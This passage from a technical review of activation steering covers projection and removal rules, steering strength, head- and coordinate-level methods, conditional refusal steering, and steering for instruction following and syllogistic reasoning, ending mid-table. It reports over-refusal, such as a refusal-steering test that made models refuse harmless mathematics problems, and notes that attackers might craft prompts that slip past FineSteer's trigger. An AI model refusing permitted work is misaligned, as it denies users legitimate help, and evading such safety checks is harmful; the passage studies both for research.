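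Moving every token to the same value also removes the variation among tokens along the direction. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) proposes two gentler variants that change a token only if a linear probe places it on the wrong side of its boundary. The first moves those tokens to a target value. The second reflects them across the boundary, so tokens closer to it move less. With a boundary at 3, a projection of 2.9 becomes 3.1 and a projection of 1.5 becomes 4.5.

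### Removing a direction

To suppress a behaviour, a researcher can subtract a vector, or remove the state's whole component along the direction:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

This is the projection rule with a target of zero. Zhu and Zhu describe it as ordinary addition with a strength that depends on the state, α = −h · u. The states (1.5, 2) and (4, 2) both become (0, 2), so later blocks receive no information from this direction about which state had the property.

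Removal sets a state's projection onto the direction to zero, but states without the property can have a nonzero projection. In the example, their average is (2, 2), and removal takes every state well past it. Setting the projection to 2 instead would leave a state closer to an ordinary one without the property. Later blocks may also write the direction back into the residual stream, so removal at a single layer may not last.

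### Why too strong a push breaks the text

The reason is easiest to see when the vector enters just before the unembedding. Each token's logit then changes by α · m_w, where m_w = v · U_w, and the softmax turns this into:

p_α(w) ∝ p_0(w) · e^(α · m_w)

Suppose a model is about to begin a sentence and has only three candidates: "The" with a probability of 90%, "the" with 9% and "lower" with 1%. A vector for lowercase text gives them m-values of 0, 2 and 3. These numbers are invented for illustration.

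| α | "The" | "the" | "lower" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2 | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| 3 | 1% | 31% | 69% |
| 5 | 0% | 6% | 94% |

The correct word, "the", becomes more likely up to about α = 2 and then less likely. A token's probability rises with α as long as its m-value is above the average m-value, weighted by the current probabilities. That average also rises with α, so it passes the m-values of more and more tokens. When α is large enough, the model writes "lower" at nearly every step, even where it doesn't fit the sentence.

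Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, proved that this rise and fall is typical in a simplified model where a concept is a set of tokens. The probabilities of tokens outside the target concept peak at a lower α than those of tokens inside it. This leaves a "sweet spot", a range of α where the target tokens have become more likely but the probability has not yet collapsed onto a few of them. The peaks also lie at different α for different contexts, so any fixed α is a compromise. The paper tested these predictions on eleven language models.

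When the vector is added at a middle layer, rescaling makes the problem worse, because each later block scales its input to a standard length before using it. If αv is much longer than h, the rescaled sum points almost exactly along v, so the later blocks receive nearly the same input for every prompt.

### Angle and length

Adding a vector turns the hidden state towards u and usually changes its length. In the example, moving the state from (1.5, 2) to (4, 2) raises the cosine of its angle with u from 0.6 to 0.89 and its length from 2.5 to 4.5. Some methods instead rotate the state and keep its length, assuming that only the angle carries information about the property.

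Aparin and Gaintseva tested this assumption on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. The assumption held for reading a property from the hidden states. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a linear probe for sentiment was right 92.5% of the time on the original states and 92.4% after every state had been scaled to length 1. A probe given only the length was right 53.4% of the time, close to chance.

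For steering, length did matter. They compared two ways of bringing every token to the same cosine γ with u. Rotation keeps the length. The alternative adds exactly as much of u as the token needs, where s is the token's present cosine:

α = ‖h‖ · (γ√(1 − s²) / √(1 − γ²) − s)

For h = (1.5, 2) and γ = 0.8, this gives α = 1.17 and the state (2.67, 2), with length 3.33. Rotation gives (2, 1.5), with length 2.5. Both states make the same angle with u, but rotation shrinks the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the property, from 2 to 1.5.

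With small pushes, the two methods did about equally well. With large ones, rotation often raised perplexity much more and lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by more. Making the rotated states 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 at γ = 0.7 and changed results on the target behaviour by at most about 2.5 percentage points. Aparin and Gaintseva hypothesize that a state of fixed length has limited room, so a strong push leaves less of it for everything else the model needs. They steered at only one depth, and with ordinary fixed-α steering, restoring the original length afterwards made little difference.

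### Steering parts of a layer

Adding a vector to the residual stream changes every coordinate of the hidden state. In 2023, Kenneth Li and others published Inference-Time Intervention (ITI), which changes the outputs of selected attention heads instead. They used linear probes to find the heads whose outputs best separated true from false answers, and added a vector only to the outputs of those heads. A head that separates the examples well is not always a good place to steer, and in some heads the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

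Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, narrowed the intervention to single coordinates. Steering all of one head in LLaMA2-7B-Chat, with the better of two existing methods, raised accuracy on yes-or-no questions from 70.5% to 73.7%. Steering just one of that head's 128 coordinates raised it to 74.5%, while steering other coordinates lowered accuracy. The 74.5% figure is biased upward because they tested every fourth coordinate and picked the best of the 32 after seeing the scores.

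Their method, AUSteer, makes the choice from contrastive pairs. For each coordinate it counts how often the value is higher in the good example of a pair than in the bad one, and how often it is lower. The larger of the two shares is the coordinate's score r. AUSteer keeps at most 100 coordinates with the highest scores and scales each of them:

x′ = x + γx, with γ = αr if the value is usually higher in good examples, and γ = −αr if it is usually lower

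Because the change is proportional to x, it adapts to each input, but it can also move x the wrong way. For example, if a coordinate is −1 in good examples and −2 in bad ones, scaling it up moves it towards the bad ones.

The table gives the average accuracy on five tests of common sense and arithmetic. Plain addition here means adding a difference in means to the residual stream.

| Model | No steering | Plain addition | ITI | AUSteer, attention heads | AUSteer, feed-forward blocks |
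|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B-Chat | 56.0% | 58.5% | 59.0% | 59.6% | 61.3% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 78.2% | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.8% | 84.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 78.6% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 83.2% | 81.5% |

The better version of AUSteer beats plain addition by 2.6 to 2.9 points, but which version is better depends on the model. On Gemma, choosing the coordinates at random lowered the score by 4.9 points, and adding a fixed amount instead of scaling lowered it by 1.9, so most of the benefit comes from choosing the right coordinates.

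### Steering only when a condition holds

A vector that makes a model refuse harmful requests also makes it refuse harmless ones. Conditional steering adds a test. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a method called CAST, which uses two vectors. The behaviour vector v produces refusals. The condition vector k comes from the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts, and the method compares it with the current state:

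h′ = h + f · αv, with f = 1 if |cos(h, k)| passes a threshold θ, and f = 0 otherwise

The published version also applies a small transformation before the comparison. A search over the training prompts sets the threshold θ, the layer for the test, and whether steering starts above or below θ. In Hermes 2 Pro, an 8-billion-parameter model, the test took place at layer 7 and steering began when the value fell below 0.048. Once steering starts, it continues for the rest of the answer.

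On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts, CAST raised Hermes 2 Pro's refusals of harmful requests from 19.3% to 83.3%, and its refusals of harmless ones only from 1.0% to 2.4%. Qwen 1.5 Chat's refusals rose from 45.8% to 90.7% on harmful prompts and from 0% to 2.2% on harmless ones. Adding the behaviour vector without the condition raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in all seven models. CAST can also combine conditions, as in "refuse if the prompt contains hate speech or asks for legal advice", or reverse them, so that the model answers only questions about health.

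CAST's weak point is the test that decides whether to steer. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which presents a competing method, found that CAST scored 0% on two sets of mathematics problems with every model tested. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the test's values for mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the model refused to solve them. The test can also fail to turn steering on when it should. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which varies the steering strength instead of switching it on or off, reports that CAST's trigger often stayed off on Gemma 2 2B, so CAST did little to reduce toxic output. K-CAST, a variant for logical reasoning, bases the steering on the most similar known examples.

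Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FineSteer*, changed both the test and the vector. Their test starts from prompts that are known to need steering and finds the principal components V of their hidden states, with mean μ. For a new prompt it measures how much of the state's distance from μ lies within that subspace:

s = ‖Vᵀ(h − μ)‖² / ‖h − μ‖²

If h − μ is (3, 4) and the subspace is the first axis, s is 9/25, or 0.36. Prompts with a high s get the full push, and the push shrinks quickly as s falls below a threshold. The method then builds a vector for each prompt. It sorts the differences between good and bad answers into clusters and uses the cluster centres as a small set of vectors. It mixes these according to the prompt's hidden state, and a small network makes a final correction.

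Weng and colleagues tested FineSteer on Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of up to 9 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct they also switched off each part in turn:

| Version | Truthful answers on TruthfulQA | Disguised harmful requests blocked | School mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 48.4% | 4% | 97% |
| Test, but one fixed vector | 50.9% | 88% | 94% |
| Vector for each prompt, but no test | 54.8% | 97% | 34% |
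| Complete FineSteer | 54.3% | 97% | 95% |

The second row is the closest comparison with plain addition, and FineSteer improves on it by 3.4 points in truthfulness and 9 points in blocking. Without the test, as the third row shows, the model lost most of its ability in mathematics. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct the gain in truthfulness was larger, from 45.5% without steering to 62.4%, while ITI reached 50.4%. Weng and colleagues warn that an attacker might write harmful prompts whose hidden states stay outside the subspace and so escape the test.

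### Learned paths

All these methods move the state in a single step. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, trained a network to move it in several small ones. The network, called FLAS, reads the current state and a short description of the concept in words, and computes the next step:

h_(k+1) = h_k + (T/N) · g(h_k, t_k, description)

Here g is the network, N is the number of steps (usually three), and t_k is the distance already covered. T sets the strength, as α does. If g always returned the same vector v, the result would be h + Tv, which is plain addition.

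Because g is recalculated from the current state before each step, the path can bend. In a version with ten steps, the paths for different concepts started in similar directions and then turned towards separate regions. The total push also differed between tokens, with an average cosine of 0.29 between the pushes. Plain addition gives every token the same push, so the cosine is 1.

Jin and colleagues steered at layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Gemma-2-9B-IT and had GPT-4o-mini score each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, on following the request and on fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is 0 if any of them is 0. On concepts from the training set, plain addition of a difference in means scored 0.178 on the smaller model and 0.322 on the larger one, while FLAS scored 1.025 and 1.185. On concepts outside the training set, FLAS scored 1.015 and 1.113.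 It scored 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, where Jin and colleagues did not test plain addition.

More of this gain comes from using a trained network to compute the push separately for each state than from the bending path. With a single step, FLAS still scored 0.837 on new concepts with the smaller model, far closer to its full score than to that of plain addition. For the 2-billion-parameter model, the network has 98 million parameters and was trained on 16,000 concepts. Every new language model needs its own network.

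## Can steering make a model follow instructions?

Stolfo and colleagues tested most directly whether steering can make a model follow instructions, by trying to replace or reinforce written instructions with steering vectors. They define an instruction as a rule that a user can add to almost any request and that constrains one aspect of the answer. For example, "Answer in lowercase" can follow a question about football or tax law. They compute each vector by taking the model's mean activation on requests with the rule and subtracting its mean activation on the same requests without it.

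They read the hidden states at the last token of the input, which in a chat model is normally the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They added each vector at a single layer and, for format rules, set the strength with the projection rule from the previous section.

Stolfo and colleagues took their requests from IFEval. Each IFEval prompt mixes a request with one or more rules, so they had GPT-4o remove the rules and then combine each bare request with each format rule. Removing the combinations that occur in the test set left about 450 examples per rule for computing vectors and choosing layers. They tested the instruction-tuned versions of Phi-3 Mini, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B on rules about format, length, and words that must or must not appear.

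### Format rules

The format test had 163 prompts covering 12 rules, such as using no commas or answering in a particular language. When the prompt left out the rule, 10% of answers passed the check by chance, and steering raised this to about 30%. When the prompt included the rule, between 60% and 90% passed without steering, depending on the model, and steering clearly helped only two of the four models.

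Results varied widely between the rules included in these averages. The researchers steered for a rule only if steering at some layer helped on a validation set, and the table shows in how many of the four models they found such a layer.

| Rule | Rule not in the prompt | Rule in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All capitals | 4 | 4 |
| All lowercase | 4 | 3 |
| No commas | 4 | 3 |
| A set number of bullet points | 4 | 3 |
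| Answer in quotation marks | 3 | 3 |
| Valid JSON | 1 | 3 |
| Title in double angle brackets | 1 | 0 |
| Several labelled sections | 0 | 3 |
| An exact closing sentence | 0 | 3 |
| One of three fixed answers | 0 | 0 |

The validation set held only eight examples per rule, so one extra correct answer could make a layer count as helpful. Still, the rules at the top are about the surface of the text, and steering helped with them in every model. With Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, steering alone produced correctly cased text more often than the written rule did. For titles and fixed answers, steering was sometimes so strong that the model only repeated characters, such as angle brackets.

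Results varied just as much between languages. Without a written rule, steering towards German, Italian, Portuguese or Russian helped in all four models, and steering towards Punjabi or Gujarati helped in none. Multiplying Phi-3's vectors by the unembedding matrix hints at what they contain. The German vector raised the scores of German words such as "die" and "im", while the Urdu vector raised those of "Islam" and "Pakistan". The Urdu vector therefore seems to contain associations with the language as well as the language itself.

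Results depend heavily on the settings. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, tested the same kind of vector on Gemma-2-9B-it at layer 31 with a fixed strength. With neither a written rule nor steering, none of the answers were in lowercase. The written rule raised this to 80.0%, and the difference in means raised it to 95.6%. For JSON, the difference in means reached 97.6% without a written rule, although Stolfo and colleagues had found no useful layer for that case in the same model. Different strengths may account for much of the gap, as may Stolfo and colleagues' safeguard, which discarded any layer where even one validation answer was predictable enough to look like repetition. Xie's JSON answers all began with the stray word "fastjson", which suggests that the vector encoded more than the format.

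Stolfo and colleagues found that steering slightly lowered the quality score GPT-4o gave the answers, by about as much as adding the written rule did. Some answers got much worse. When Phi-3 was steered towards capitals, it wrote a story about a villain that alternated between calling her redemption a miracle and calling it a teaching, and its score fell from 1 to 0.4. Asked about the thirteen colonies, the steered model added Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi to the list, and the score fell from 0.8 to 0. A perplexity check can catch the problem in the story but not the false list of states, which reads as fluently as a true one.

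### Length and single words

Stolfo and colleagues computed a single vector for conciseness, since a separate vector for every possible length limit would be impractical. They used 50 requests with and without phrases such as "Be concise". The table shows Phi-3's answers, at different steering strengths, to a request for a movie plot involving dreams, fist fighting and a superpower.

| Strength | Sentences | Words |
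|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 324 |
| 5 | 9 | 228 |
| 10 | 10 | 203 |
| 20 | 3 | 81 |
| 40 | 1 | 23 |

The word count falls at every step, so the steering strength controls length here, although it can't specify an exact length such as four sentences. A verbosity vector lengthened answers in the same way. On 200 requests that already set a limit of one, two, three, four or five sentences, adding the conciseness vector at strength 20 improved compliance at all five limits. Vectors for exact lengths, such as "Answer using 4 sentences", brought significant gains in four cases out of five when the prompt also stated the length.

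Steering a model to include a particular word requires a separate vector for each word, but each vector takes little computation. The researchers appended requests such as "please include the word", followed by the word itself, to 20 unrelated questions, and took the difference between the model's mean activations with and without the request. Steering with these vectors raised the share of answers that contained the word in both Phi-3 and Gemma 2 2B, with and without a written instruction in the prompt.

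Their first attempt at *excluding* words failed. They built a vector in the same way from instructions not to use a word, and adding it often made the word more likely. For the instruction to avoid "books", the unembedding matrix showed that the vector raised the logits of "books", "Books" and "book". An instruction that forbids a word also mentions it, and the mention dominated the difference between the two prompts. Subtracting the vector for including the word worked better. Asked how to document an item in the business software SAP without using the word "step", Phi-3 wrote "By following these steps" with only the written instruction, and "By following this comprehensive guide" with steering.

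Stronger subtraction removed the word more reliably but gradually lowered the quality score. At the strengths chosen for word rules, the largest average quality loss was about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Two rules at once, and vectors from another model

Users often want a model to follow several instructions at once. Earlier attempts to merge several steering vectors into one had largely failed, so Stolfo and colleagues added each vector at the layer that had worked best for its own instruction. On Phi-3, combining the vectors for a format instruction and for conciseness improved compliance with both, and so did combining those for lowercase text and for leaving out a given word. They expect problems when two instructions conflict, but did not test such pairs.

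They also took vectors from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models and added them to the base versions, which have learned only to continue text. The vectors worked in both model sizes. On Gemma 2 2B, they steered the base model better than vectors computed from the base model itself. The base model's later layers could therefore already respond to the direction, and instruction tuning had produced a cleaner version of it.

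### Is there a general direction for compliance?

Each of these vectors represents a particular rule. A single direction for following instructions of any kind would be more useful. In *Do LLMs “Know” Internally When They Follow Instructions?*, Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2025) looked for one by training linear probes to predict whether a model would comply.

In the original IFEval, each type of instruction comes with a different small set of about 20 tasks, so a probe could pick up differences in topic rather than in instruction type. Heo and colleagues therefore wrote a new dataset in which five types of instruction share the same 100 tasks. The instructions require the answer to include certain keywords, avoid certain keywords, use a word a minimum number of times, contain placeholders in square brackets, or end with an exact sentence. They ran LLaMA-2-7B-chat, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3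 and Phi-3-mini-128k on the whole dataset, checked each answer with a program, and trained the probes on the hidden states from successful and failed answers.

They tested the probes in two ways. First, they trained a probe on 70 tasks and used it to predict success on the other 30. Second, they trained a probe on four types of instruction and used it to predict success on the fifth. The table gives the AUROC for the hidden state just before the response starts. Its last column is calculated from their published success rates.

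| Model | New tasks | New instruction type | Ranking prompts by type alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.88 | 0.55 | 0.91 |

The probes did well on new tasks, and about as well before the response as after it. Heo and colleagues conclude that models may in some sense "know" in advance whether they will comply. The same method performed close to chance on a new type of instruction. They repeated the test with 23 types of instruction, in case four had been too few to learn from, and the averages stayed between 0.44 and 0.57. Phi-3's probe scored 0.13 on one category, so it usually ranked failures above successes, the reverse of the pattern it had learned from the other categories.

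The last column suggests that the probe could have reached its good scores just by recognising the type of instruction. The five types differ greatly in difficulty. Phi-3, for example, met the word-frequency rule every time but ended with the required sentence in only 14% of cases. A classifier that recognised only the type, and ranked each prompt by how often the model succeeds at that type, would have a higher AUROC than the probe in all four models. This explanation assumes that one probe covered all five types, as the description of the split suggests. It would also explain why the probe failed on types it had never seen.

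Steering with the probe's weights had a real but small effect. Heo and colleagues added them at the last layer:

| Model | Unsteered | Random direction | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B-chat | 57% | 55% | 59% |
| LLaMA-2-13B-chat | 61% | 54% | 65% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 58% | 56% | 64% |
| Phi-3-mini | 71% | 63% | 74% |

In one case, the task was to write a résumé with three required keywords, and steering raised the number used from one to three. The share of compliant answers that GPT-4 rated highly stayed the same or rose slightly. The probe was trained on all the prompts used to test steering, but training it on 70% of them and steering on the rest gave similar, slightly worse results. Steering in the opposite direction gave less convincing evidence. It lowered success from 58% to 54% on Mistral and from 71% to 60% on Phi-3, but a random direction also lowered it,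 to 56% and 63%.

None of this supports a general compliance direction. The direction that raised success came from the same five types of instruction that it then improved, and the probes failed on types they hadn't seen in training. A company whose assistant must always follow the same few rules might be able to train a detector for them, but it can't expect that detector to work for a rule it adds later.

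Tests of compliance also show that following different rules takes different skills. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) scored models on 21 constraints and found that models nearly always met some, such as avoiding contradictions, while Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 excelled at certain constraints and failed badly at others. *LIFT* (2026) found the same unevenness in much stronger models. All the frontier models it tested were close to perfect on document structure and emoji counts, but scores varied most on letter case, lists, tables and code snippets. On code snippets, Kimi K3 scored 0.98 and the other three frontier models scored between 0.73 and 0.83.

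### Why the wording mattered more than the difficulty

Heo and colleagues then asked what their direction represents. They took 20 prompts that forbid certain keywords and wrote five new versions of each prompt for each of three kinds of change. The first kind replaced the task with a more familiar one. The second made the rule easier, for example by cutting a list of four keywords to one. The third reworded the prompt but kept its meaning, so that "Write a resume for software engineer" became "I want you to write about software engineer resume". For each kind of change, they averaged the hidden states of the new versions, subtracted the hidden state of the original prompt, and measured the cosine between this difference and the probe's direction.

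In both LLaMA-2 models, rewording the prompt moved the state along the direction more than an easier rule or a more familiar task did. Heo and colleagues infer that models fail at simple instructions partly because small changes in wording disturb how they encode the prompt. This would also explain why rewriting a prompt often helps, since the new wording may move the state into a region where the model tends to comply.

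The evidence for this is thin. The experiment used only two models and 20 prompts, all with one type of instruction. It measured where rewording moved the hidden state but not whether the reworded prompts succeeded more often. But a separate project found the same sensitivity to wording while building steering vectors.

### Instructions as sets of features

*SAIF* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that a difference-in-means vector built from a single sentence, such as "Translate the sentence to French", barely worked when the same instruction was worded differently, because the vector had captured the wording as much as the task. The paper's method, also called SAIF, starts from six versions of each instruction, three in English and one each in Chinese, German and Japanese, and uses an SAE to look for features that respond to all of them.

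For each feature j, SAIF counts how often the feature is off without the instruction and on with it, over N = 800 pairs of inputs:

C_j = (number of pairs in which feature j switches on) / N

It keeps the 15 highest-scoring features. It then multiplies each feature's decoder row by the feature's average activation on prompts that contain the instruction, and adds the results to the hidden state at the last token.

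He et al. tested steering on Gemma-2-2b-it, Gemma-2-9b-it and Llama-3.1-8B. The five tasks were translating into French, Chinese or English, summarising, and including a keyword. GPT-4o-mini judged each answer five times, and the majority verdict was used. Steering without a written instruction produced a fully correct answer in just over 30% of cases. Llama-3.1-8B reached about 30% on French translation.

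The paper also reports a "loose" accuracy of around 65% for French translation, close to what a written instruction achieves. That figure is much less impressive, because it counts any answer that contains words from the instruction. One counted answer, to an English sentence about a divorce, included "Please translate the translation into French". A failed answer was just the word "Translation" repeated dozens of times.

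No single feature was enough to make the model follow an instruction. One of the selected features responds strongly to phrases such as "translated from Russian", yet steering with it alone succeeded in 0% of cases. On French translation, results stayed near zero with fewer than five features, improved at around ten, peaked at 15 and declined towards 30. He and colleagues conclude that an instruction consists of several concepts, and that features beyond the first 15 add noise.

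The number of features needed depends on the instruction. In Xie's experiments on Gemma-2-9B-it, steering with one feature produced lowercase text 91.1% of the time and steering with another did so 92.2% of the time, close to the 95.6% from steering with the difference in means. For JSON, the best single feature reached only 43.9%, and a feature whose label mentioned JSON reached 0%. The labels of the two lowercase features seemed unrelated to letter case and concerned things like audio and punctuation. So a feature's label is a poor guide to the effect of steering with it.

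SAIF also worked only at the end of the network. On Gemma-2-2b-it, the loose accuracy for French fell from 64% at the last layer to 33% one layer earlier, and steering at still earlier layers led to repetition. This is the reverse of the usual finding that steering works best at middle layers. A likely reason is that a vector added at the last layer acts almost directly on the logits. The main French feature at that layer raises the logits of "French", "France" and "Paris", which could easily produce answers that talk about French translation without translating anything.

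### Instructions that depend on several layers

Steering with a vector assumes that adding one direction at one layer supplies the instruction. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (Bigoulaeva, Rohweder and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models store instructions that way. The researchers used eight tasks with very short answers and OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, in a base version and two instruction-tuned versions. In one pair of tasks, the same adjective followed an instruction to give either its comparative form or its antonym.

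They recorded the hidden state at the punctuation mark that ends the instruction. They then ran the model on the adjective alone, preceded by a meaningless token, and replaced that token's hidden state with the recorded one. If the model now gives the antonym, the copied state must have carried the instruction.

Copying the state at one layer helped only a little. Copying it at two layers together often helped more than the two separate gains combined:

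effect(layers i and j) > effect(layer i) + effect(layer j)

On whether an animal can fly, the best pairs of layers in the 1-billion-parameter model included 3 and 7, and 3 and 4. The inequality held on average for every model and task. The main measure was the reciprocal rank of the correct answer, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third. Moving from second to first place raises this score so much that two independent pushes can appear to reinforce each other. However, the logits of the correct answers showed the same pattern.

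The task was nonetheless easy to identify from the hidden state. Bigoulaeva and colleagues wrote 200 versions of each instruction, and a linear probe identified the task more than 98% of the time. The states for different tasks are therefore linearly separable, although their effects on the answer do not add up linearly.

To find out how the model uses these states, they traced how information flowed from the instruction to the answer in the 1-billion-parameter models, following the tokens each attention head attended to most. Mostly the same heads were active for every task in the earliest layers, but the active heads in later layers differed from task to task. They conclude that an instruction's hidden state acts as a "circuit selector" that determines which later parts of the network process the question.

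This picture could explain why a vector at one layer often works only partly, since it supplies one piece of a signal that later layers read from several places. It fits less well with the success of the vectors that Stolfo and colleagues moved into base models, because Bigoulaeva and colleagues report that base models form the same kind of instruction states but that only instruction tuning lets those states select circuits. The results may differ because lowercase text needs a steady change in style, while finding an antonym requires a different operation on the input.

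### Amplifying the written instruction

Kang and Kim (2026) present a method called DIRECTER in *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection*. Instead of adding a vector, it makes the model attend more to an instruction already in the prompt, and undoes this change whenever the change leads to an implausible word.

An attention head decides how much weight to give an earlier token by comparing two vectors. The current token supplies a query q, and every earlier token supplies a key k, computed from its hidden state. The score is:

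score = (q · k) / √d

Here d is the number of dimensions, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to 1. DIRECTER multiplies the keys of the instruction's tokens by 100, which also multiplies their scores by 100. If an instruction token has a score of 0.5 and another token has a score of 1, their weights are 38% and 62%. After scaling, the scores are 50 and 1, and the instruction token gets practically all the weight. An instruction token with a score of −0.5 would instead go to −50 and get almost no weight. Results were stable for factors from 10 to 100,000.

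Such a drastic change would ruin the text if it applied at every step, so the method checks each token. The model first computes its ordinary probabilities p, and then the probabilities with scaled keys. If the steered model prefers token s and the ordinary model prefers token o, the method accepts s only if:

p(s) ≥ 0.5 · p(o)

For example, suppose the rule is to put the answer in quotation marks. The ordinary model gives "The" a probability of 50% and an opening quotation mark 30%. If the steered model's top choice is the quotation mark, the method accepts it, because 30% is more than half of 50%. At 20%, the method would reject it, halve the number of layers with scaled keys, and try again. If no setting passes, the method uses the ordinary model's choice. The method drops the least influential layers first, based on a measurement, made once per prompt, of how much scaling the keys at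 each layer disturbs the other layers.

The next table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The IFEval column counts a prompt only if the answer obeys all of its rules. The other columns use school mathematics problems that require a set format. PASTA, an earlier method, reduces attention to everything outside the instruction, and SpotLight raises the instruction's share of attention to a target level. Kang and Kim tuned the strength of both on IFEval.

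| Method | IFEval | Mathematics, correct format | Mathematics, correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 73.5% | 79.2% | 82.7% |
| Asterisks around the instruction | 75.3% | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 74.8% | 98.9% | 87.1% |
| PASTA | 76.5% | 98.9% | 62.7% |
| SpotLight | 76.3% | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| DIRECTER | 78.8% | 99.1% | 86.9% |

PASTA is a clear case of oversteering. It produced the right format nearly every time but lost 20 points on the mathematics. DIRECTER kept both the format and the accuracy, although a few worked examples in the prompt did equally well on these problems. DIRECTER's gain on IFEval was smaller on other models, at 0.3 points on Llama-3.2-1B, 3.2 on Qwen-2.5-3B, 2.0 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 1.9 on Qwen-2.5-14B, and another method scored slightly higher on two of these.

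Kang and Kim also tested parts of the method separately, using the average of two IFEval scores on Llama-3.1-8B. The average was 77.5% without steering and 81.8% with the full method. Choosing the layers at random gave 80.2%. Scaling the keys of random prompt tokens instead of the instruction's tokens gave 79.2%, so more than a third of the gain does not depend on amplifying the instruction. Fixed steering at many layers did far worse than the version that checks each token, and adding the check to PASTA and SpotLight improved both at their original settings.

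The method slowed generation by about 16%. GPT-4o-mini rated its text 4.40 out of 5, against 4.39 for unsteered text. The check also restricts the method to tokens that the ordinary model rates at least half as likely as its most likely token. The method can therefore favour the instruction when tokens have similar probabilities, but it can't produce a behaviour that the written instruction hasn't already made plausible.

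### Why lowercase is easier than a closing sentence

Stolfo and colleagues found a layer in every model where steering helped produce lowercase text, even when the prompt did not mention the rule. For the rule that a response must end with an exact sentence, they found no such layer in any model unless the prompt contained the rule. A short program can check either rule, but the two differ in ways that affect how well steering works.

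The lowercase instruction is the same in every prompt, but the required closing sentence changes, for example from "You cannot fail with the steps listed above." to "Is there anything else I can help you with?" The difference in means averages over all these prompts, so whatever is specific to one sentence largely disappears. Phi-3's hidden states support this explanation. When Stolfo and colleagues plotted each prompt's vector in two dimensions, those for lowercase, JSON and "no comma" formed separate clusters, while those for closing sentences were scattered. The model therefore can't get the closing sentence from the averaged vector when the prompt leaves it out. When the prompt does include the sentence, the vector only has to strengthen an existing instruction, which may be why it then helped in three models out of four.

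Timing also matters. The lowercase instruction applies to every token of the answer, so a constant push suits it, but the closing-sentence instruction applies only at the end. The researchers read their vectors at the last token of the prompt, often hundreds of tokens before the closing sentence is due. Ye and colleagues got their strongest vectors from states just before a behaviour begins, and by that standard the last prompt token is a good place to read a vector for lowercase but a poor one for the closing sentence. A constant push towards the words of the closing sentence would also affect the middle of the answer, much as the title vector filled answers with angle brackets.

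The method in *Steer Like the LLM* varies the push from token to token, as written instructions do. It trains a small probe to estimate the right strength for each token from its own hidden state:

h′ = h + α · max(0, w · h + b) · v

Here w and b are the probe's weights and constant, v is the steering vector, and α sets the overall strength. Training adjusts w, b and v until the steered states resemble those that a written instruction produces. In principle, such a probe could stay at zero until the answer is nearly finished, but it would still need a vector for the right sentence.

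The models also often fail to end with a required sentence when the prompt states the rule. In the experiments of Heo and colleagues, 14% to 27% of answers ended with the required sentence, while 79% to 94% included the required keywords. An approach that amplifies the model's existing tendency to comply therefore has a weaker tendency to amplify here.

Steering can fail even when an instruction is the same in every prompt, though. "Answer with exactly one of the following phrases" always offers the same three short answers. The models Stolfo and colleagues tested followed it almost perfectly when it was in the prompt, but steering didn't work at any layer. The vector may well have contained the words of the three phrases, but it also had to make the model write one phrase in the right order and then stop.

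If the required sentence changes between requests, researchers could compute a separate vector for each one, as with single words. RealControlBench always uses "Hope this helps!", so one vector can be specific to that sentence. To compute a vector for a new sentence, a researcher would have to write it into about 20 prompts, while a user who knows the sentence can just put it in the request.

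## Can steering improve logical reasoning?

Applying the same steering vector to every prompt can work for a rule such as "answer in lowercase", but in logic problems the correct verdict changes from one argument to the next. If a vector always favours "valid" or always favours "invalid", its gains on some problems are offset by losses on others. Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by steering against a known bias in how models judge arguments, and by strengthening the part of the hidden state that verbal and symbolic proofs have in common.

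### Believable arguments and valid ones

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true, regardless of whether the conclusion is true in the real world. Psychologists showed decades ago that people often accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) found the same tendency, called a content effect, in language models. Both humans and models judged syllogisms more accurately when the content supported the logic. The effect was small on easier inferences, where both made few mistakes.

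A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, which relate three terms using "all", "some", "no" or "some … not". Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, set out to reduce the content effect by steering. They took 24 patterns of syllogism and filled them with nouns from WordNet, a database that sorts English words into categories. This gave them about 16,000 arguments of four kinds:

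| | Plausible | Implausible |
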